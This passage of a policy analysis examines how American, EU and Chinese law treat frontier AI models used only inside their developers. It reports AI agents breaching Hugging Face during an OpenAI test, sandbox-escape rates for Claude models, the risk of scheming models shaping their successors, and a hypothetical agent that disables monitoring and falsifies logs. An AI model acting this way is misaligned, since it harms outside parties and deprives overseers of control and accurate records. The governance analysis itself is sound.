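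According to OpenAI's report, the company's production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. In this respect, OpenAI had protected the public better from the models it sold than from the one it used only internally. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model is safer because nobody outside the company uses it.

The breach isn't a clear case of internal deployment, because that term covers models doing real work for the company and OpenAI was running a test. A safety rule that covered internal deployment but exempted testing might not have applied. The incident is also relevant to theft, because it showed that determined attackers could get through some of the defences around a leading developer's research systems. The agents, though, started inside the company's network, which a human thief would have had to break into first.

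### Test results and the developers' own ratings

A single incident can't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work. METR examined the four companies' internal models and concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. It also reported in October 2026 that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

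Developers also rate the risk themselves. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

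The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, but it would still mean 31 such events in every thousand runs. The rate may be lower in everyday use, where the sandbox should be stronger and most tasks give an agent less reason to leave it. It may also be higher, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

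### Flaws passed to later models

Developers increasingly use one model to build the next. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei saying that Anthropic's model Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". A model in that role could pass on a flaw through the training code it writes or the training data it prepares. The code stays in use after the company retires the model.

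The flaw might be an ordinary programming mistake. Stix and colleagues worry more about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If a company unknowingly used such a system to automate its research, the system could gain access to more of the company's resources and influence the training of its successors. The danger would be greater if the system had also replaced some of the safety researchers.

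A defender of an exemption could reply that the successor will undergo its own tests, and be subject to any legal duties that apply at release, before it reaches a customer. This is a good answer for ordinary mistakes that the tests can find, but it is weaker if the developer used the flawed model to help design the tests. The same flaw could then affect both the successor and its tests, a common mode failure like the one that disabled both gas regulators in the Merrimack Valley.

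### The dispute over faster research

The remaining route doesn't require anything to go wrong inside the company. If AI makes AI research much faster, a developer could move from one generation of models to a far more capable one before governments, security teams or competitors knew the first existed. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because a company's internal choices determine what it can release later, and when.

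The most thorough outside study of the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

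The published part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

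METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and stressed how uncertain they were. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old level using the estimate of 1.9, or about 1.3 times using the lower estimate of 1.4. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

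*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a small pilot experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models that METR assigned at random. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than staff estimates of how much time AI saves them, but the pilot covers only one task with an easily measured result. It also compares two models, so it does not measure the speed-up over working without AI.

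Outsiders have little chance of checking the main estimate. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Even METR, which had that evidence, says much of what it saw had more than one plausible interpretation.

Released models may also give a misleading picture of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in ability and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but that this reading can't be defended once internal models are included. If he is right, a regulator that learned about models only when companies released them would have missed the acceleration.

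Anthropic's reports show how much outsiders' understanding can depend on access to unpublished information. Its public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was accurate according to the company's central estimate, but readers couldn't tell whether the speed-up was close to a factor of two or far below it.

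In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risks from the models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

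### Reasons to expect slower effects

Most of the measured acceleration is in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. This is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

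Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve itself.

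The scores are rising quickly, though. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by about 17 points between the two reports.

METR's staff saw a similar weakness in judgment. They asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because a company can move faster when AI writes its code and runs its experiments, even if people still choose which ones to run.

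Computing power may also become a limit. Experiments need it, so a company with far more automated researchers may just have more experiments waiting to run. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the strongest versions of this objection are wrong, because progress at Anthropic has already doubled without hitting that limit. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later, and considers runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

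In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They expect AI to transform society eventually, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what models can do. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly an AI system finds it.

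If they are right, society would have more time to adapt even if a developer's research accelerated without outsiders knowing. But the limits they describe apply mainly to effects that depend on others adopting the technology. A frontier developer that automates its own research has to reorganise only itself, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone outside OpenAI to adopt them.

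## How American AI laws treat internal use

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three laws cover models used only inside their developers. California's has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from 2027. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as built on one "core regulatory template", so a reader who understands California's law will understand most of the other two.

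### What California means by "deploy"

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. Anyone who starts training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties concerning internal use apply only to large frontier developers.

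Under the Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A developer can therefore give an unreleased model to METR for testing, and let its own staff use the model for years, without deploying it.

The definition matters because the Act requires a transparency report only for models that are deployed, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. Before or at release, a developer must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. If the Act contained nothing else, it would be a clear example of the release-based regulation that Kwon and Casper criticise.

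The Act's other main duties don't depend on the word "deploy". It defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The risk must be that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A model used only inside its developer could still carry out a cyberattack or escape control.

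Every large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders, and cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

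The Act sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a developer can commit to a demanding procedure or to very little. But once its framework is public, a developer that breaks its own rules violates the Act. Mississippi's industrial exemption likewise gives a company's internal rules legal force.

### The undefined word "extensively"

The California Legislature didn't define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff who use a model, the computing power they spend on it, the share of the company's code it writes or how freely its agents act. A model can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. If five researchers each run a thousand agents, the model has few users, but most people wouldn't call its use limited. Each developer will probably decide for itself, in its framework, what counts as extensive use, much as a Texas manufacturer has to decide which changes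 to its plant are "reasonable modifications".

The gap is narrower than it first looks, because the word appears only in the clause about reviewing risks before a decision. The clause on managing the risks of internal use and the duty to report those risks to the state have no such qualifier. The vagueness mainly affects timing, since a developer that introduces a model gradually could delay the review until the model is already part of its daily work.

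California's procedure for updating some of the Act's definitions doesn't cover "deploy" or "extensively". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year to the meanings of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

### What the state finds out

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule in writing, and the Act doesn't require the Office to agree to that schedule. The Office receives the company's own conclusions, but not the model and not necessarily the test results.

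The Office must restrict access to these summaries, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. Starting in January 2027, the Office will publish an annual report on safety incidents, with the details combined and anonymised, but the Act requires no equivalent report on the summaries. The public will learn what the first filings contained only if a developer or an official chooses to describe them. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety. That is plausible for a document explaining how a model might evade its monitors, but less plausible for the fact that a company has such a model.

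Frontier developers of every size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow, though. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the high thresholds in the definition of catastrophic risk. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to elicit it.

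On this definition, OpenAI probably didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach to California, because the breach apparently injured nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage. The deception category might apply if the models misled OpenAI's monitors in the process. OpenAI could reply that any deception happened during a test, although the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. California's law covers internal models, but its incident rule may well not have applied to the best-documented case of one harming outsiders.

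### Whistleblowers, penalties and companies with nothing to sell

Employees are a more important source of information when a model is unreleased, because customers and independent researchers cannot notice problems with it. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The same protection covers reports of violations of the Act by the developer.

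Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting a concern contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

This is close to the legal protection that Elden wants for engineers in industry. But it only protects people who choose to speak, and doesn't give them a professional engineer's duty to act. It also leaves out many of the people who know an internal model best. A programmer who works with the model's agents all day probably isn't responsible for managing incident risk, so she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

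Only the attorney general can seek the Act's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Smaller developers face no civil penalty under the Act.

The revenue test may also leave developers that keep everything in-house with the fewest duties, because a company that sells nothing may fall below the revenue threshold unless it has a wealthy affiliate. If Safe Superintelligence keeps to its plan of releasing only one product, it could train a model far above the computing threshold and still not have to give California a framework or summaries. It would still have to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

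### New York's register of developers

New York's RAISE Act changed substantially after Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). They replaced the original article with one modelled on California's, so descriptions of the earlier text may not apply to the final law. The final version drops the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

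The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of "deploy" and its clause on extensive internal use, and like California's law it doesn't define "extensively". An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can write rules to implement it, so the office could presumably define the word. The office must also agree to any departure from quarterly summaries. It may share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's clause on sharing information mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

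New York also requires registration. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement. Because the rule covers development, a company that releases nothing still has to register. British Columbia's permit requirement for engineering firms is similarly broad.

The disclosure statement, however, is much less demanding than the permit. It gives the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts, but doesn't list its models. The developer renews it every two years and pays a share of the office's costs. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of registered developers.

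The Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model that a company trained in Texas and used only in California would seem to fall outside it, but the Act might cover the model if a few employees ran it from an office in Manhattan.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. This exemption does not cover a company's research department, whereas the Texas engineering exemption covers a manufacturer's. The university exemption probably matters little for now, because few universities could afford to train a model above the threshold.

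The Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use assessments from public disclosure if developers submit them under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, though a journalist seeking the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

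Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes registration, as in New York, and whistleblower protection, as in California, and adds a mandatory audit.

Registration starts in January 2027, and the duty to have a framework starts a year later. The clause on internal-use summaries has no starting date, so the duty to provide them seems to begin when the Act takes effect. Developers may therefore have to summarise their risk assessments for Illinois for most of a year before it requires them to explain how they make those assessments. This should cause few problems, because California already requires a framework from the same companies.

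From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

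The audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the internal-use duties, so an auditor would check whether the developer carried out the review it promised to do before using a model extensively, and whether it sent its summaries to the state. This goes further than the self-certification in OSHA's process safety standard. But the auditor mainly checks the developer's compliance with the Act and with its own framework, so an unambitious framework could pass.

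One clause shows that the drafters were thinking mainly of released models. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years", so it is unclear how long a company that has never deployed one must keep its report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
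| Trigger for a public report on a model | Release | Release | Release |
| Framework covers internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Alternative to quarterly summaries | Developer chooses a reasonable schedule | Office must agree | Agency must agree |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
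| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on the day California's governor approved SB 53. The bill uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 but defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Unlike California's definition, this one has no exception for outside evaluators, so giving a testing organisation a model to run on its own computers might count as deployment.

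The bill bans deployment by any developer that hasn't taken part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. That ban doesn't affect a developer with no plans to release its model. But the bill also requires participation from anyone who builds or owns an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. The department could demand the code, training data and weights of a model that is never released.

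A developer's objection that a purely internal model isn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" would look weak if staff or data centres in several states used the model, as they would at most frontier developers. The fine of at least $1 million a day makes this a much more serious threat than any of the state laws. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

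The FRONTIER Act deals with internal use more directly. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with bipartisan support, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the July text, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would explain how they decide "whether to internally utilize" a model. The text omits "extensively," which removes the argument about how much use is enough. Developers would also send the Department of Commerce quarterly summaries on internal use.

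The July text also defines incidents more broadly than the states do. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would unauthorised access to its weights. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours.

Under the July bill, a licensed verification organisation would also review the largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which is harder to judge than whether the developer follows its own rules. The bill expressly extends this review to risks from internal use.

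The lower tier has a different threshold from the state laws, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would cover some heavy spenders with modest sales, but not a company with no sales.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, has since produced a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

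MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. On its own, such a rule gives a company that keeps its model in-house no reason to apply. If internal use carried no comparable duty, the rule might even encourage some developers to delay release and keep using a model internally.

The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see unreleased models if their access extends that far. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such liability suits internal use well because the victim needn't be a customer. Hugging Face, for instance, had no connection to the model that attacked it.

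### Voluntary arrangements with the White House

The executive branch has relied on agreement with the companies. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because the access period is counted back from the release date, it would never begin for a model with no planned release, and the government would see such a model only if its developer offered access anyway.

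The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, focuses on companies rather than products. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A safety team can examine a model on its first day of internal use, and an auditor of the company's controls could ask about models the company has not disclosed to customers. Whether auditors must do so will depend largely on the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments carries a statutory penalty.

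### Nine months under the state laws

To see how the laws apply, suppose a large developer with offices in California, New York and Illinois finishes training an AI model in December 2026. Staff in all three states use it from January to September 2027, and the company never releases it.

The developer must have disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois by January, though it may already have filed them because of other models. In the framework that California and New York both require, it must explain how it reviews risks before extensive internal use. If only thirty researchers use the model at first and the developer calls this a trial, it may decide that the review isn't due yet. The developer publishes nothing about the model because no third party has access to it.

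In February and March, agents begin writing training code for the company's next models, and the trial becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary work. By now the review should have happened on almost any reading of "extensively". Towards the end of March, the developer sends its first summaries to the three state offices. California's might arrive later, because the developer can propose its own timetable there. If an annual schedule counted as reasonable, the first California summary could arrive after the model's retirement. None of the three laws requires an official to approve the model's use or gives the offices the power to stop it.

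Suppose an agent switches off a monitoring tool and falsifies the log to hide this. If the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer has 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report it to California. If the agent instead uses an employee's credentials to finish a task, without deceiving anyone, the developer probably doesn't have to report it. The developer probably doesn't have to report a serious mistake in the training code either, though that could be the more lasting problem.

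The second set of summaries goes out in June and the third in September, when the developer retires the model. The laws don't require a notice of retirement or a check of the code the model leaves behind. Illinois's audits begin three months later, so the first auditor may have no reason to look at how the developer used a model it has already withdrawn. If the developer had trained the model a year later, an auditor could have checked the developer's review and summaries, and a redacted report would have become public.

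When the developer later releases the successor, it must publish its assessments of the successor's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to disclose that an unreleased model wrote much of the training code.

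## How European and Chinese rules treat internal use

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no clause like the American ones that mention internal use. Whether it covers a model used only inside its developer depends on definitions that lawmakers wrote mainly for products. China's main rules on generative AI are clearer, because they exclude technology that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public.

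*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. Pistillo, who also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, treats the question as open and gives arguments on both sides, but concludes that the Act covers most internal use. The study is part of a legal commentary whose general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

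### Systems, models and the Union market

The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems in Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. A model becomes a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override them.

A system can come under the Act when its provider, usually the company that developed it, either places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use in the Union". A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, so a company can be the deployer of a system used only inside the company. California's definition of "deploy" excludes such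 use.

The words "for own use" are the best evidence that the Act covers a developer's own staff. Supply normally involves two parties, but these words would have little purpose if a company couldn't supply a system to itself.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models mention only placing on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties don't depend on revenue, so a developer that sells nothing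 could still have to meet them.

### Four routes for internal systems

Pistillo finds four ways an internal system could fall within Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope. The simplest is that a developer puts a system into service when it gives its own staff access. The definition requires use for the system's "intended purpose", but the provider decides what that purpose is, so internal work can qualify. The developer may be based anywhere, as long as the system is used in the Union. Pistillo says it is unclear how courts will interpret that condition.

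Pistillo then argues that internal use can also place a system on the market. Under the Act, this requires supplying the system for use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anybody pays. The EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business, and Pistillo suggests reading the AI Act the same way. He admits that this strains the ordinary meaning of placing something on the market and leaves little difference between the two triggers. The comparison also weakens his argument, because the deforestation regulation covers such use only through a special definition, which the AI Act lacks.

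The Act also applies to deployers located in the Union. If an American developer gives its European staff a coding agent built in California, the company could count as a deployer because those staff use it. This reading fits the text well and doesn't require an argument about markets.

The last route covers companies outside the Union when somebody in the Union uses their system's output. Pistillo's example is a foreign developer that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff. This route could prevent a company from avoiding the Act just by keeping the system outside the Union.

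Falling within the Act's scope through one of these routes doesn't in itself create many duties. The heavier duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as employment and critical infrastructure. A 2026 amendment postponed those duties until December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). An internal system that assigns work to employees or evaluates them would probably be high-risk, but an agent that writes training code probably wouldn't be. For a frontier developer, the more important question is whether the duties for general-purpose models apply.

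### Whether an internal model is on the market

The strongest argument that the Act does not cover models used only internally rests on the wording of Article 2(1)(a). It applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but to providers of general-purpose models only if they place those models on the market. The difference looks deliberate. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. On this reading, a developer that never releases a model does not have to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, however capable the model is.

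Pistillo's main reply is based on Recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A frontier developer has to connect a model to tools, code and computing power before its staff can do much with it, so nearly every useful internal model would qualify.

He adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover internal systems that use specialised models, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, but not those that use more capable general-purpose models.

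The recital's next sentence, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, is a serious problem for this argument. It lifts the model duties when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 97*).

Pistillo also says that the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, but he omits the conditions. According to Freshfields, the example covers only internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats both conditions. The Commission therefore thinks that some internal use places a model on the market, but it doesn't go as far as Pistillo.

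The next sentence, which states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", supports Pistillo. Because it comes straight after the exception for internal processes, it is most naturally read as excluding those models from the exception. A developer could answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that begin once a model is on the market, which would leave the original question unanswered.

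A developer could also object that Recital 97 can't create a trigger that the articles leave out. Pistillo uses the same principle when he rejects a reading of Recital 109 that would widen the Act's research exclusion. He would presumably reply that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means. That defence is reasonable, but the case for covering internal models then depends heavily on a recital, which has less legal force than the articles.

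The Commission's position makes it hard for frontier developers to tell which internal uses are "essential". If an internal model writes most of the training code for the next product, the company can't easily call that work inessential, but it could say that its engineers would have written the code anyway, only more slowly. A model that analyses users' private data is easier to classify. It affects their rights, so the Commission would probably treat it as covered even if the company never sold access to it.

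The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. None of the changes Mayer Brown lists from the 2026 amendment settles the question.

Mayer Brown describes a limited in-house exemption in the Commission's July 2026 guidelines on transparency. Providers normally have to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, but they may not have to for strictly technical industrial applications whose output only a few professionals will see and nobody will share outside the company. This exemption is easier to justify than a general exemption for internal models, because unmarked content can't mislead the public if it never leaves the company.

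### The research exclusions

Even if the Act covers internal use in general, Article 2(6) excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. A developer could argue that a model used only to improve other models meets this description, and that the code it writes is therefore also outside the Act.

Pistillo thinks the exclusion is much narrower. A model that the legal or personnel department also uses has more than one purpose. A general-purpose model that the company later assigns to its researchers wasn't specifically developed for science. Recital 25 also treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research, and says that the Act applies once a company puts the resulting system into service.

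The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Its category of product and process research includes scaling up production in a pilot or full-size plant. By analogy, Pistillo would exclude small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault, and models they build to study how neural networks work internally. He would not exclude work that improves a company's training methods or makes better use of its chips.

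Distinguishing scientific research by its scale has weaknesses. Pistillo himself points to the Large Hadron Collider, which is scientific and enormous. A developer could also cite the EU's data protection regulation, under which scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. If courts used that broader definition instead of the one in REACH, much of a frontier developer's research could count as scientific. The developer would still have to show that the model had no other purpose, and that requirement is probably a more reliable limit than any definition of science.

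A company might try to meet that requirement by building a special research system around an ordinary general-purpose model. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the system might qualify even though the model doesn't. Pistillo leaves this possibility open. If courts accepted this reading, a developer could put its automated researchers outside the Act by giving them software that nobody else uses.

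Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo explains that this exclusion concerns work done on a model, whereas Article 2(6) concerns work done with one. Training a model and testing it for faults would therefore fall outside the Act, at least in part, but using the finished model to write code for its successor would not fall under this exclusion. The same distinction may also answer the argument based on the definition of a general-purpose model, since a model in daily use is no longer a prototype.

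The distinction is harder to apply to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was testing its internal-only research model, so Article 2(8) might exclude the test if the company hadn't yet put that model into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep the test inside a sandbox. If staff were already using the model for other work, the exclusion presumably wouldn't apply.

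The Commission has also kept some research out of the model rules by raising the computing threshold for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft suggested 10^22 operations. The Commission raised this to 10^23 after deciding that several of its smaller examples were unrepresentative, because academic and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. The higher threshold does not help frontier developers, whose models are far above either figure.

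### The Code of Practice

Providers can show they meet the model duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

For models with systemic risk, signatories to the Code must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. None of the American state laws contains an equivalent rule. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories would have to consider that use, which is the one that most concerns writers on internal deployment.

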